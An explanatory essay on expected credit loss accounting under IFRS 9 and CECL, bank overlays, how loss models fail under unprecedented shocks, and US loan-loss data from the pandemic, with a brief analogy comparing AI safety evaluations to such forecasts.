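# Overlays and Models in Forecasting Losses and AI Safety under Unprecedented Shocks

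## Expected credit losses, loss models and overlays

Expected credit loss (ECL) is a lender's probability-weighted loss on its loans. International and US accounting rules now require banks to book this loss before any borrower has defaulted. The bank deducts the amount from the value of its loans as a loss allowance, and every increase in the allowance lowers its profit and usually its capital. Large banks estimate the loss with statistical models fitted to records of past defaults.

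Banks in most countries report quarterly and must forecast losses for each reporting date, even if their records contain nothing like the current situation. A pandemic, an energy shortage or a trade war may matter more for the coming year's defaults than anything in those records. When the data include no similar event, the bank can change the model, or it can keep the model and use judgement to add an amount, called an overlay, to the result.

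A safety evaluation of an AI system is also a forecast. Testers observe the system on chosen inputs, tools and settings, and infer how it will behave once people use it. The inference becomes less reliable as actual use differs more from the test conditions, much as a loan model's forecast does in an unprecedented crisis.

### From incurred to expected losses

Before 2018, banks that followed international standards applied IAS 39, which allowed them to book only "incurred" losses. A bank needed objective evidence that a loss event had already happened. A bank that saw a building boom ending and expected many of its construction loans to fail the next year still had to wait, because IAS 39 excluded losses from future events "no matter how likely". US rules had a similar threshold.

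*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* (Du, Pramor and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 90 studies for the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, describes how incurred-loss accounting affected lending. In good years few loans showed a loss event, so allowances stayed low and new lending looked cheaper than it was. In a recession, banks had to absorb the losses they had put off as well as new ones. Their capital fell just when investors were least willing to supply more, and lending less could be the quickest way to repair their capital ratios. After the 2007–09 crisis, critics described provisions under these rules as "too little, too late".

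The evidence that slow loss recognition makes banks cut lending more in recessions is decent but not conclusive. Beatty and Liao (2011) found that US banks that were slower to recognise losses made larger cuts. But borrowers also want fewer loans in a recession, and in their review, Du, Pramor and colleagues found only one study, on Spain, that separated banks' willingness to lend from customers' demand.

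The G20 governments asked the accounting bodies for improved rules on loan losses in April 2009, without waiting for better evidence. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) finished its standard, IFRS 9, in July 2014, and it took effect in January 2018. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued its own version, Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL), in June 2016. According to the US banking agencies' joint statement in the Federal Register (2020), CECL applied to larger listed companies for financial years starting after 15 December 2019, and to everyone else three years later.

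Banks now book losses earlier. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Request for Information* response to the IASB, which draws on data from early 2023, put EU banks' allowances at about €36bn for loans in good standing and €72bn for loans whose risk had risen significantly. Cover for non-performing loans had barely changed, averaging 44.1% in the last three years of the old standard and 44.9% under the new one, so banks do not seem to have simply relabelled existing provisions. It is much less clear whether earlier booking also steadies lending. Du, Pramor and colleagues found five studies comparing the old and new rules on this point. Two suggested that expected-loss accounting could make the lending cycle worse, and three suggested the opposite. All five were working papers, and their results depended heavily on their assumptions about banks' behaviour.

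The reform also requires banks to be good at forecasting, because an expected-loss allowance depends on a forecast. An incurred-loss allowance could be late, but it was based on something that had already happened.

### The three stages of IFRS 9, and CECL

Under IFRS 9 (as reproduced on EUR-Lex), a new loan normally starts in Stage 1, where the bank books 12-month ECL. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank books lifetime ECL. The bank also books lifetime ECL for Stage 3 loans, which are credit-impaired, for instance because the borrower is in serious financial difficulty. Bankers call the move from 12-month to lifetime ECL a stage transfer.

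"12-month ECL" means the whole loss that the bank expects from defaults within the next year, however long that loss takes to arrive, rather than the cash it expects to lose during that year.

To decide whether a loan belongs in Stage 2, the bank compares today's risk of default over the loan's remaining life with the risk at the outset, so a loan that was risky from the first day can stay in Stage 1 as long as it gets no riskier. The same absolute change matters more for a safer loan, so a rise in the probability of default (PD) from 0.5% to 1.5% is more significant than a rise from 5% to 6%. As a backstop, IFRS 9 presumes a significant increase in risk once payments are more than 30 days late, unless the bank has evidence otherwise. But the bank must not wait for late payments if it can get forward-looking information at reasonable cost. If it can't see the change in individual borrowers,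 it can assess a group of loans together, such as all its loans to one industry or region. This is especially useful in a sudden shock, when the bank may know that hotels are in trouble long before it can identify the hotels affected.

A stage transfer can abruptly multiply the allowance on a loan. In a worked example on the site that publishes *IFRS 9 impairment*, a loan with five years to run has a 12-month ECL of $2,224 and a lifetime ECL of $6,722. Even a small deterioration in the borrower's risk between two reporting dates would roughly triple the allowance if it carried the loan over the threshold for lifetime ECL.

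Under CECL, which has no stages, a US lender records expected lifetime losses on the day it makes or buys a loan, as the accounting firm BDO explains. The lender forecasts economic conditions only for the period it can support with reasonable forecasts, then reverts to its historical loss experience, according to Deloitte's *On the Radar*. IFRS 9 similarly lets a bank extrapolate for distant years. The two standards give more similar totals in a severe downturn, because more IFRS 9 loans have by then moved to lifetime estimates.

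### How banks calculate the loss

A common way to calculate ECL multiplies three quantities. PD is the probability of default. LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral. EAD, or exposure at default, is the amount that the borrower owes at that point. The bank works out the product for each future year, discounts it to the present, adds up the years, and then averages the totals over several economic scenarios:

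ECL = Σₛ w(s) × Σₜ [ PD(s,t) × LGD(s,t) × EAD(s,t) ÷ (1 + r)^t ]

Here w(s) is the probability the bank gives scenario s, and the weights add up to one. PD(s,t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in year t, having survived until then. The discount rate r is normally the loan's effective interest rate when the bank first recorded the loan. For a Stage 1 loan the sum stops after twelve months; for Stage 2, and under CECL, it runs to the end of the loan. Because of discounting, a borrower who pays in full but late still causes a small credit loss.

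The third year of the loan in *IFRS 9 impairment* illustrates one term of the sum. The borrower would owe $64,500, the PD for that year is 3% and the LGD is 80%, so the expected loss is $1,548. Discounting over three years at 7.9% reduces this to roughly $1,230.

The scenarios are easier to follow without discounting. Take a book of loans worth 1,000m, an LGD of 40% and a horizon of one year. The bank considers three states of the economy:

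| Scenario | Weight | PD | Loss in that scenario | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 1.5% | 6.0m | 3.6m |
| Downturn | 30% | 3.0% | 12.0m | 3.6m |
| Severe downturn | 10% | 6.0% | 24.0m | 2.4m |
| Weighted average | | 2.4% | | 9.6m |

The ECL is 1,000m × 40% × 2.4%, or 9.6m. A bank that looked only at the most likely scenario would have booked 6m. The 9.6m is an average across the three scenarios, none of which produces that loss, so a loss of 6m or 24m at the end of the year would not by itself show that the bank had estimated badly.

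Using the average PD gives the correct ECL here only because LGD and EAD are the same in every scenario. In a real slump, the values of houses and other collateral tend to fall as defaults rise. If LGD in the severe downturn were 60%, the loss there would be 36m and the correct ECL 10.8m. Multiplying the average PD of 2.4% by the average LGD of 42% would give only about 10.1m, because it does not account for PD and LGD rising together.

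The severe scenario's 6% PD is the least reliable number in the table. The bank can check the baseline PD against many ordinary years, but it has to estimate the severe PD from a handful of past recessions, perhaps none of which resembles the shock it now fears. If the true PD in that scenario were 12%, the ECL would be 12m and the allowance would be a fifth too low, even though the scenario has only a one-in-ten chance of occurring.

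Banks usually estimate these PDs in two steps. A rating model scores each borrower on its own characteristics, and a macro model then adjusts the PDs, and often the LGDs, using forecasts of GDP, unemployment and similar variables. Both steps depend on past data. For example, banks use earlier downturns to estimate how far defaults rise when unemployment rises by one point.

### What the standards require when the data runs out

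IFRS 9 requires an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate of expected credit losses that reflects the time value of money. The bank must use all reasonable and supportable information that it can get without undue cost or effort, about past events, current conditions and the economic outlook. Under the EUR-Lex text, the bank uses historical losses as a base, but must adjust them for conditions that did not affect the historical period and remove past effects that no longer apply. A bank with too little loss data of its own may use its peers' data.

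IFRS 9 does not require a bank to use a statistical model. The bank can place a loan in Stage 2 on qualitative grounds, without a model, and relatively simple modelling may be enough to estimate the loss. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, states in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) that IFRS 9 does not limit the estimate to risks with sufficient historical data. A bank that leaves out a trade war because its data do not include one is in effect estimating the extra loss at zero, which it would find hard to justify.

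Because ECL must be unbiased, it is neither a worst case nor a best case, and a bank may not add a margin just because the times are uncertain. An overlay that corrects for a risk missing from the model fits the standard, but a general cushion does not, even if it is prudent. Bank supervisors rarely complain that an allowance is too high, because they want banks to survive, whereas accounting standards exist to inform investors and creditors.

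In their Federal Register statement, the US agencies similarly say that a lender whose loss records cover only recent periods should supplement them with external, peer or industry data, or with "qualitative factor adjustments", which closely resemble overlays.

### Overlays and in-model adjustments

IFRS 9 does not define "overlay", so the ECB wrote a definition for its review of some fifty banks. It defines an overlay as an adjustment that the bank makes "only after the model is operated". An in-model adjustment is one that the bank makes before or during the model run. It may override an input such as the GDP forecast, alter a parameter such as the probability of default (PD), or change the calibration.

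Suppose the bank in the example decides that an energy shortage would make its severe downturn worse than any in its records. It could raise the PD in that scenario from 6% to 8% and run the model again, which would bring the average PD to 2.6% and the ECL to 10.4m. Or it could keep the model's 9.6m and add an overlay of 0.8m. Both methods initially give the same total, but the higher PDs may then move some loans over the threshold into Stage 2, where the ECL covers lifetime losses. The overlay leaves every loan in its current stage unless the bank reassesses the stages separately.

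The ECB found that overlays made up roughly a quarter of the loss coverage on performing loans (Stages 1 and 2) at the end of 2023. It considers a well-founded overlay better than forcing a new risk into a statistical model with too few observations, which damages the model, and it considers ignoring the risk the worst option. The European Systemic Risk Board accepts that overlays may be necessary where historical data is missing, but worries that wide discretion makes banks' figures harder to compare.

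Inconsistent terminology makes comparison harder still. Banks also call overlays "management adjustments", "top level adjustments" and "post-model adjustments". The European Systemic Risk Board counts adjustments inside the model as overlays too, so the same bank would have a higher share of overlays under its usage than under the ECB's. The Board has asked the IASB to define overlays in the standard.

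In the UK, the term "post-model adjustment" extends beyond loan-loss accounting to model risk in general. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) treats model risk as a discipline in its own right and sets expectations for banks' models generally. Its consultation draft, *Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), proposed that banks apply such adjustments whenever they used a model as an exception, whatever the model was for.

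The most misleading term is probably "macro-overlay". Some banks use it for the macro model that feeds GDP and unemployment forecasts into PDs. This model is part of the ordinary calculation, and many banks built theirs before 2018 to prepare for IFRS 9. When a bank reports that its macro-overlay covers geopolitical risk, it may mean only that it has run the old model on a more pessimistic GDP forecast.

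## Where a loss model fails under an unfamiliar shock

A bank that reruns its old model on a worse GDP forecast will book a larger allowance, but it may still miss most of the losses from a new kind of shock. The model turns the economic forecast into an allowance through several calculations, each of which relies on a pattern in past data that the shock may have broken. A bank that checks only the total allowance can't tell which pattern broke, and can easily fix the wrong part of the model.

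### From the economic forecast to the allowance

In each scenario, the macro model turns the economic forecast into PDs and LGDs, and the bank uses the PDs both to assign each loan to a stage and to calculate its ECL. A PD that is too low therefore understates the loss in each year and can also keep a loan in Stage 1 when it belongs in Stage 2.

Macro models are usually built on only 20 to 30 quarters of data, according to *Transmission of Macroeconomic Shocks to Risk Parameters* (Rojas and Dias, 2018). Rojas and Dias, who worked at Santander in Brazil, used 28 quarters to link one portfolio's LGD to GDP, unemployment and an interbank interest rate, and then projected LGD under four scenarios. The forecasts from an ordinary linear regression overlapped, so a worse scenario did not reliably produce a higher forecast loss. They attribute this to the regression's assumption that a shock has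 its whole effect at once, whereas borrowers and lenders adjust slowly, and the effect of unemployment in particular lasted for several quarters. Their own model spreads each shock's effect over later quarters, but it is still estimated from only 28 quarters of data.

One common type of macro model compresses the whole economy into a single number. Perederiy (2015), in *Endogenous Derivation and Forecast of Lifetime PDs*, derives it from a simple account of default. Each year a borrower's assets earn a return, part of which depends on the economy and part on the borrower's own luck:

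return = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·ε

The borrower defaults if the return falls below a threshold, which the bank sets so that defaults occur at the borrower's average rate. For a given state of the economy only ε remains uncertain, and the PD for that year is

conditional PD = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ·Z) ÷ √(1−ρ))

- PD is the borrower's one-year probability of default, averaged over good and bad years.
- Z is the state of the economy. Zero is a middling year, negative values are bad years, and about one year in 44 falls below −2.
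- ε is the borrower's own luck, on the same scale as Z and independent of it.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in returns that comes from the economy.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation, so Φ⁻¹(2%) is −2.05.

EU capital rules prescribe a ρ of 0.15 for residential mortgages. With that ρ and a PD of 2%, a Z of −2 makes the expression inside Φ equal to (−2.05 + 0.77) ÷ 0.92, or −1.39, so the conditional PD is about 8%. If Z is −4, the conditional PD is about 29%. In a median year, when Z is 0, it is about 1.3%, which is below 2% because a few very bad years raise the average.

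The bank still has to connect Z with its economic forecast. It can infer past values of Z from past default rates and then regress them on GDP and unemployment.

Losses per default usually rise in a bad year as well, but banks have less data on them. Alaghmandan, Arora and Streltchenko (2026), in *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses*, describe the method behind a climate exercise that Canadian regulators ran in 2024. Where a bank has no direct estimate of LGD in a scenario, they approximate it from the change in PD:

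new LGD = Φ(Φ⁻¹(new PD) − Φ⁻¹(PD) + Φ⁻¹(PD × LGD)) ÷ new PD

If the LGD starts at 40%, the rise in PD from 2% to 8% takes it to about 49%. The expected one-year loss on 1,000m of loans goes from 8m to about 41m, compared with 33m if the bank had kept the LGD at 40%. The method is convenient, but any error in the PD also affects the LGD. Alaghmandan and colleagues recommend it only as a proxy and warn that it may work badly when different things drive PD and LGD.

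Forecast errors also build up over the life of a loan. Banks often calculate lifetime PDs by moving borrowers between rating grades each quarter, with probabilities that depend on the economic forecast. Rostampour (2025), in *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models Under Forecast Uncertainty*, shows that an error in one quarter's forecast carries over into the ratings of every later quarter. His result that lifetime PDs never settle down assumes that sizeable forecast errors recur forever, and his simulation uses an artificial portfolio. For a five-year loan, the practical problem is that if economists underestimate the severity of a recession's first year, the model starts the remaining four years with ratings that are too good.

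### Inputs beyond the fitted range

If the worst year in the bank's records had a Z of −2, the bank has some evidence for the 8% figure but none for the 29%, which comes entirely from extending the formula to a Z lower than any on record. Other formulas would fit the same history about as well. The table compares the one-factor curve with two others that agree with it at Z = 0 and Z = −2. The logistic curve assumes that the log-odds of default rise in a straight line as Z falls, and the exponential curve multiplies the PD by the same factor each time Z falls by one.

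| Z | One-factor | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| −1 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| −2 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| −3 | 17% | 19% | 21% |
| −4 | 29% | 38% | 53% |

Between +1 and −2 the curves differ by at most about a third of a percentage point, and no bank has enough recessions on record to tell them apart. At −4 the highest estimate is almost twice the lowest. The logistic version is a realistic alternative because Alaghmandan and colleagues also use log-odds to adjust PDs for climate scenarios.

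The choice of ρ matters just as much. Perederiy cautions that the regulatory value of 0.15 for mortgages includes a penalty for their long maturities, and he reports that banks' internal models use 0.005 to 0.05 for retail loans. Lowering ρ from 0.15 to 0.05 would reduce the PD at Z = −4 from 29% to 12%. A bank estimates ρ from the years it has seen, and if years are independent, a bank with 30 quarters of data has only about a one-in-six chance of having seen a year with Z below −2.

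Giving the severe scenario a higher probability does not help much either, because it only multiplies whatever PD the model gives for that scenario. Folpmers (2020), in *The Effects of COVID-19 on Expected Credit Loss Modeling*, noted that banks were doing this early in the pandemic and argued that it was not enough, because the scenarios themselves had changed.

The bank can at least anticipate this failure by checking whether the forecast inputs lie inside the model's operating boundary, the range of conditions in which the bank expects the model to perform reliably.

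### A changed link between the economy and default

A loss model can fail when its inputs are ordinary but borrowers respond to them differently. Suppose households have taken on much more debt since the bank fitted its model, and the economy now affects them twice as much. The coefficient on Z has doubled, but the PD in a middling year is still 1.3%. A year with Z = −2 then produces a PD of 29%, which the old model would give only for Z = −4. Because the bank has seen a recession of this size before, a check on the inputs does not flag anything unusual.

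Levy and Daly (2020), both of Moody's Analytics, point out in *COVID-19* that each recession brings its own mix of government spending and monetary support, which makes past links between the economy and credit quality a poorer guide. If a government replaces the wages of people who lose their jobs, a model fitted to recessions without such support will forecast too many defaults. They also describe how demand and supply in the car industry fell together and prices sometimes rose in mid-recession. A lender that repossesses cars would then recover more than usual, although its model associates recessions with higher losses given default.

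LGD also depends on the bank's own conduct. *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025), a letter to UK banks' finance chiefs, reported a continuing risk of "historical bias" in LGD estimates. A bank may plan to restructure the debts of struggling companies, as it did in the past, but the companies may go into liquidation instead. Its recoveries from earlier restructurings are then of little use for estimating what it will recover from a liquidator.

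### A missing driver

Some shocks barely change the variables in the model. In *Overlays and in-model adjustments*, McCaul and Walter (2023) report how 51 euro-area banks answered ECB questions about energy supply, supply chains, environmental risks, inflation and geopolitics. Banks lack the historical data that a conventional loss model needs for these novel risks. Some banks replied that their existing macro models already covered these risks. McCaul and Walter disagree, because models from before 2018 lack sensitivity to the new risks "by definition".

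A loss model built before an energy shortage will still predict somewhat higher probabilities of default if the shortage cuts GDP and raises unemployment. But it will miss the harm that does not pass through GDP or unemployment. A glassmaker can fail because its gas bill has tripled while national output hardly moves, and a household with two secure jobs can default because its mortgage payment has doubled.

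Banks can evidently take years to add even an obvious missing driver to their models. In its feedback for 2022–23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority pressed banks to question whether their models captured the effect of higher inflation and interest rates on what borrowers could afford. By September 2025, Bailey saw more banks using interest rates as a key driver in new retail models, but practice still varied. He added that the full effect of higher rates on borrowers might not yet have appeared.

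Trade policy is a harder case. The ECB (2025) describes a year of escalating trade tensions and new US import tariffs. If tariffs hardly varied during the years in a bank's data, the bank can't estimate their effect on default by adding them to the regression.

### Location shifts

Routine tests rarely expose a missing driver before it matters, and forecasting theory offers a good explanation. Economic forecasts are sometimes far worse than a model's record would suggest, and Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, conclude that the "key culprit" is the location shift, a change in the average level around which a variable moves. The Economics Observatory gives a 5% unemployment rate as an example of such a level.

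Suppose the true default rate, in percentage points, follows

default rate = 2 + 0.3 × (inflation − 2) + random error

and the bank's model leaves inflation out. As long as inflation averages 2%, this costs the bank very little. The missing term averages zero, so a constant forecast of 2% is right on average, and if inflation hardly moves it is almost as precise as a forecast from the true equation. Then average inflation rises to 8%. The average default rate becomes 3.8%, but the model still forecasts 2%. It will be too low by about 1.8 points year after year, until somebody changes the constant.

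If inflation stays around 2% but its effect on defaults doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast errors get larger but still average zero. Clements and Hendry call this a stochastic break, and consider such breaks hard to detect and often not very damaging to forecasts. Leaving out a variable is also fairly harmless as long as its average doesn't change. Forecasts fail systematically when the average of something outside the model changes.

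A good past fit gives no protection against this, because it measures how well the model explained movements around the old average, not whether that average will last. A bank could have the exact equation for its historical period and still fail if the equation's constant changed on the day of the forecast. Clements and Hendry add that a break depends as much on the model as on the world. A model that included inflation, with the right coefficient, would have kept working at 8% inflation.

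Many models make matters worse by pulling their forecasts back towards the old average. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists vector autoregressions and several other standard macroeconomic models among them, so the GDP forecast that a bank feeds into its loss model may already be pulled towards that average. Loss models often do the same. Perederiy doesn't use macroeconomic forecasts, which he calls "notoriously unreliable", and instead lets Z drift back to zero at a fixed rate, so that every PD returns to its long-run value.

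Suppose that half of Z carries over from each year to the next, the long-run PD in the model is 2%, and a permanent change in the economy has raised actual defaults to 4% a year. The model fits the first 4% as a bad year, with a Z of about −1.1. It forecasts 3.1% for the next year, 2.5% for the year after and 2.3% for the third. When defaults are 4% again the next year, the model again forecasts 3.1% for the following year. The bank can repeat this error for years, explaining each result as bad luck.

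Clements and Hendry's theory mostly concerns linear models, but a PD responds nonlinearly to the economy. Lenders are probably worse off than the theory suggests, because a changed coefficient in a loss model can itself produce a location shift. In the example of the indebted households, where the economy's effect on default doubled, the extra defaults in bad years far outnumber those avoided in good years, so the average PD over all years rises from 2% to about 4.4%.

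### Averaging over unequal sectors

A model with the right variables and a stable history can still fail because it treats different borrowers the same way. Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers export, and a foreign government imposes a tariff on their goods. The exporters' PD rises from 2% to 15%. The other 90% of borrowers stay at 2%, and GDP is flat because spending at home makes up for the lost exports. The PD for the whole portfolio is now 10% × 15% + 90% × 2%, or 3.3%, but a model driven by GDP still gives 2%. On 1,000m of loans with an LGD of 40%, the expected loss over one year should rise from 8m to 13.2m, but the model's estimate stays at 8m. If the bank also uses the model's PDs to assign stages, the exporters stay in Stage 1, although their risk of default has risen more than sevenfold.

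A bank can underestimate its losses even if it has the national average right. Suppose half of the borrowers face a Z of −4 and the other half a Z of 0. The average is −2, for which the one-factor formula gives a PD of 8%. But the two halves have PDs of 29% and 1.3%, which average about 15%. In this range the PD rises faster as the economy worsens, so averaging the shock before calculating the PD gives too low a figure whenever the shock is uneven.

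Each past recession also hit different industries hardest. Levy and Daly contrast the 2001 recession, which hit technology and telecoms, with the 2008–09 crisis in finance and the pandemic's effect on hotels and leisure. A model driven by national unemployment can't capture these differences. Levy and Daly think even "restaurant" may be too broad a category, because a takeaway in Utah and an expensive dining room in Manhattan had little in common in 2020. Bailey likewise warns that too few segments can mask risks, and he found that UK banks had generally made less progress with their corporate models than with their retail ones.

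### Payment holidays that hide defaults

The failures described so far make the forecast wrong, but the bank can still check it against defaults as they happen. A payment holiday removes this check, because borrowers who are allowed to postpone their instalments cannot fall behind on them. In the bank's records, a borrower who will never pay again looks the same as one who took the holiday as a precaution. In November 2020, Levy and Daly wrote that millions of deferred payments had left the size of the coming wave of defaults unclear.

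Payment relief also removes a signal that banks use to assign loans to IFRS 9 stages. The presumption that risk has risen once payments are more than 30 days late has no effect if no payments are due. Folpmers reports that the ECB also advised that sector-wide payment relief need not count as a significant increase in risk or trigger a stage transfer. This was reasonable because an offer open to a whole sector reveals little about any one borrower, but banks then had to find the weak borrowers in some other way.

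The shock can distort forecasts even after it ends, because the bank will eventually use these records to re-estimate its model. Suppose it has two earlier years on file. Unemployment was 5% in one, with a default rate of 1.5%, and 8% in the other, with a default rate of 3%. Each extra point of unemployment went with half a point of extra defaults. Then a shock raises unemployment to 12%. The old relation implies a default rate of 5%, but payment holidays keep the recorded rate at 1.5%. A straight line fitted to all three years is almost flat, with defaults falling by 0.02 points for each extra point of unemployment. In the next recession, the re-estimated model would forecast no increase in defaults, even without payment holidays to prevent or delay them.

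A real data set has more than three observations, but the shock year would still have a disproportionate influence on the estimate because its unemployment rate is so far from the others. The late defaults can distort the estimate further. They arrive when the payment holidays end, perhaps while unemployment is already falling, so defaults appear to be associated with a recovering economy.

Support may also have prevented some of the defaults for good. In that case the 1.5% is accurate, but it is a poor basis for forecasting defaults in a recession without support. While the holidays last, the bank can't know how many defaults support has prevented and how many it has only postponed.

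### What more data would cure

Defaults hidden by payment holidays mostly become visible with time. Once the holidays end, the bank can trace each deferred loan to its outcome and correct its records, but too late for the allowances it had to report in the meantime.

Finer data would help most with the averaging problem, since a bank can find out which of its clients export without waiting for a crisis. But if it divides its borrowers too finely, it will have too few defaults in each group. The Canadian climate exercise sorted 36,000 listed companies into 25 industries, nine regions and six grades of credit quality. If a bank kept every combination separate, it would have 1,350 groups of about 27 companies, and at a PD of 2% a typical group would have about one default every two years. Perederiy's rule of thumb is that a reliable estimate of Z needs more than 10 or even 20 defaults, which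 at that PD means more than 500 or even 1,000 borrowers. The Canadian method avoids such small groups by assuming that companies in the same industry respond similarly to a scenario, once their other features are accounted for.

To estimate losses from shocks beyond the fitted range, the bank needs data from more bad years. Adding borrowers from the same years helps little, because a bank with a million loans and 28 quarters of data has observed the economy only 28 times. Longer records and data from other countries' crises would add only a few severe years. Under the one-factor model, Z falls below −4 about once in 30,000 years. If such years are more common than that, the assumption that Z is normally distributed is also wrong.

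A longer history can make a model's loss forecasts worse when the link between the economy and default has changed, or when an average has shifted, because the extra data come from conditions that no longer exist. Only data from after the change would help, and the bank has to book its first allowances before it has any. In *Evidence-based supervision*, Buch (2025), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, calls this the "risk assessment paradox": tools that rely on past data may become less useful just when uncertainty makes forward-looking assessments most necessary. She still wants banks and supervisors to keep their models, but to compare the results of several and apply judgement.

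What a bank can do about a missing driver depends on whether that driver has ever varied in anybody's data. The bank could learn something about how inflation affects default from records from the 1970s or from countries with high inflation, provided the borrowers were similar enough to its own. For a tariff with no precedent in any lender's records, the bank has to start from its borrowers' accounts and work out how much they sell abroad, how thin their margins are and how long their cash would last.

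## Loss forecasts in the pandemic and in later shocks

The 2020 pandemic caused the first severe recession after banks began booking expected losses, and several of these failures occurred together. Unemployment rose far beyond the range in the models' data, governments replaced much of the income that people lost, and payment holidays hid which borrowers were in trouble. US banks set aside money for heavy losses that never came, and in 2021 they returned much of it to profit. It is still hard to say whether they forecast badly or whether their forecasts would have been reasonable if governments had done less.

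### What US banks booked and what they lost

A provision is the amount a bank adds to its loss allowance in a given period, which reduces its profit. A charge-off removes a loan the bank no longer expects to collect, and uses up part of the allowance. If the bank decides its allowance is too large, it books a negative provision, called a release, which adds to profit.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, totals these amounts for about 5,000 banks. The table combines figures from its *Quarterly Banking Profile Second Quarter 2020* (2020) and *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021*, in billions of dollars.

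| Period | Provisions | Net charge-offs | Allowance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 124.9 |
| First half of 2020 | 114.6 | 30.2 | 242.8 |
| Second half of 2020 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 236.6 |
| Full year 2021 | −31.0 | 27.4 | 178.2 |

In the first half of 2020, banks provisioned more than four times as much as a year earlier, while charge-offs rose by less than a fifth. Charge-offs then fell, coming to 0.50% of loans for all of 2020, slightly below the 0.52% of 2019, and to 0.25% in 2021. The allowance shrank by about $58bn in 2021. Charge-offs used up $27bn of this, and banks released the other $31bn into profit.

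The allowance covers losses over many years, so eighteen months of low charge-offs do not prove that it was too large. The banks' releases from it are better evidence, because they show that the banks themselves lowered their loss estimates.

The allowance doubled only partly because of forecasts about the pandemic. Many large banks switched to CECL on 1 January 2020, before the pandemic reached the US economy. Writing for the Atlanta Fed, Wall (2020) found that allowances at a set of large banks rose by 65% in the first quarter, and attributed about half of the rise to the switch.

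Federal Reserve economists separated the two effects in a note, *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021), by comparing banks that had adopted CECL with banks that still used the incurred-loss rules. The switch alone raised the adopters' allowances by 37%. The table shows the changes that followed, each as a percentage of the allowance at the end of 2019.

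| Loan type | CECL banks, first half of 2020 | CECL banks, next 12 months | Other banks, first half of 2020 | Other banks, next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | +100 | −71 | +33 | −10 |
| Credit cards | +71 | −47 | +34 | −20 |
| Residential property | +82 | −72 | +20 | +7 |
| Commercial property | +56 | +12 | +29 | +29 |
| All loans | +76 | −49 | +32 | −1 |

The CECL banks reversed most of the increase in their mortgage allowances within a year but kept adding to their allowances for commercial property, perhaps because offices were still half empty. The other banks raised and lowered their allowances much less. Their smaller increase looks more accurate in hindsight, but they deserve little credit because the old rules gave them little choice.

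ABA Banking Journal (2022), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, objected that the pandemic was a very poor time to test CECL. It also cited preliminary modelling by large banks, which suggested that CECL would have made allowances more procyclical in 2006–10. The association represents banks that must apply the standard, but its objection about timing is fair. Loudis and colleagues themselves warn that the usual build-up of credit risk did not precede the pandemic and that the policy response was exceptional.

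The excess provisions seem to have done little damage to lending. Loudis and colleagues found significantly slower loan growth at CECL banks in only one category, a mixture of car, student and instalment loans, and growth in that category had already differed between CECL and non-CECL banks before 2020. But regulators had let banks that adopted CECL in 2020 postpone its effect on their regulatory capital, including a quarter of any later increase in the allowance. Without this relief, the same forecasts might have led to larger cuts in lending.

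### How state support kept losses down

In an ordinary recession, output falls, people lose their jobs and miss payments, some of them default, and the bank loses whatever it can't recover. In 2020 governments intervened at every step. Furlough schemes paid employers to keep workers they had no work for. Transfers and higher unemployment benefits replaced lost wages. Payment holidays suspended instalments, and state guarantees moved the loss to the taxpayer if a company defaulted anyway.

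*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts US stimulus cheques at $267bn, Paycheck Protection Program loans at $659bn and unemployment benefits at an estimated $585bn. The program's government-guaranteed loans to businesses increased banks' lending without adding much risk.

Quarterly data accompanying the Federal Reserve's *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (2021) show how far this weakened the link between unemployment and losses. After 2007, unemployment rose from about 5% to 10%, and banks' quarterly charge-offs rose from 0.14% of loans in early 2007 to 0.87% at the end of 2009. In the second quarter of 2020, unemployment averaged 13%, but charge-offs stayed at about 0.1% of loans.

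Cherry and colleagues tried to measure the missing defaults and find out what had prevented them. They used a 10% random sample of Americans with credit records, more than 20 million people, from the credit bureau Equifax. They fitted a model to mortgage data from 2006 to 2017 to predict whether a borrower was at least 30 days late, using state unemployment, local house prices, and the borrower's credit score, debts and income. They then ran the model with the actual unemployment and house prices of 2020–21.

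The model predicted that 6.85% of mortgages would be late in April 2020, and more than 3% in every later month to May 2021. The actual rate fell from 3% to 1.8%. The predictions were too high by about three percentage points on average, and between 1.5 and 2.5 million predicted defaults did not happen.

Forbearance, the US term for a payment holiday, was common enough to explain the gap. Between March 2020 and May 2021, more than 70 million people with loans worth $2.3tn entered forbearance, and they skipped $86bn of payments. For every ten mortgage defaults that were expected but did not happen, about twenty borrowers were in forbearance, fourteen of whom were skipping payments.

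The cheques and benefits people received could also explain the missing defaults, so Cherry and colleagues used a legal boundary to isolate the effect of forbearance. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, gave borrowers a right to forbearance on federally backed mortgages. Mortgages above a size limit, $510,400 in most areas, could not get federal backing, so forbearance on them was up to the lender. Borrowers just below and just above the limit should otherwise be similar. Forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common just below the limit, an increase of about a third, and the rate of missing defaults was 0.7 points higher. That again comes to about one missing default for every two borrowers in forbearance.

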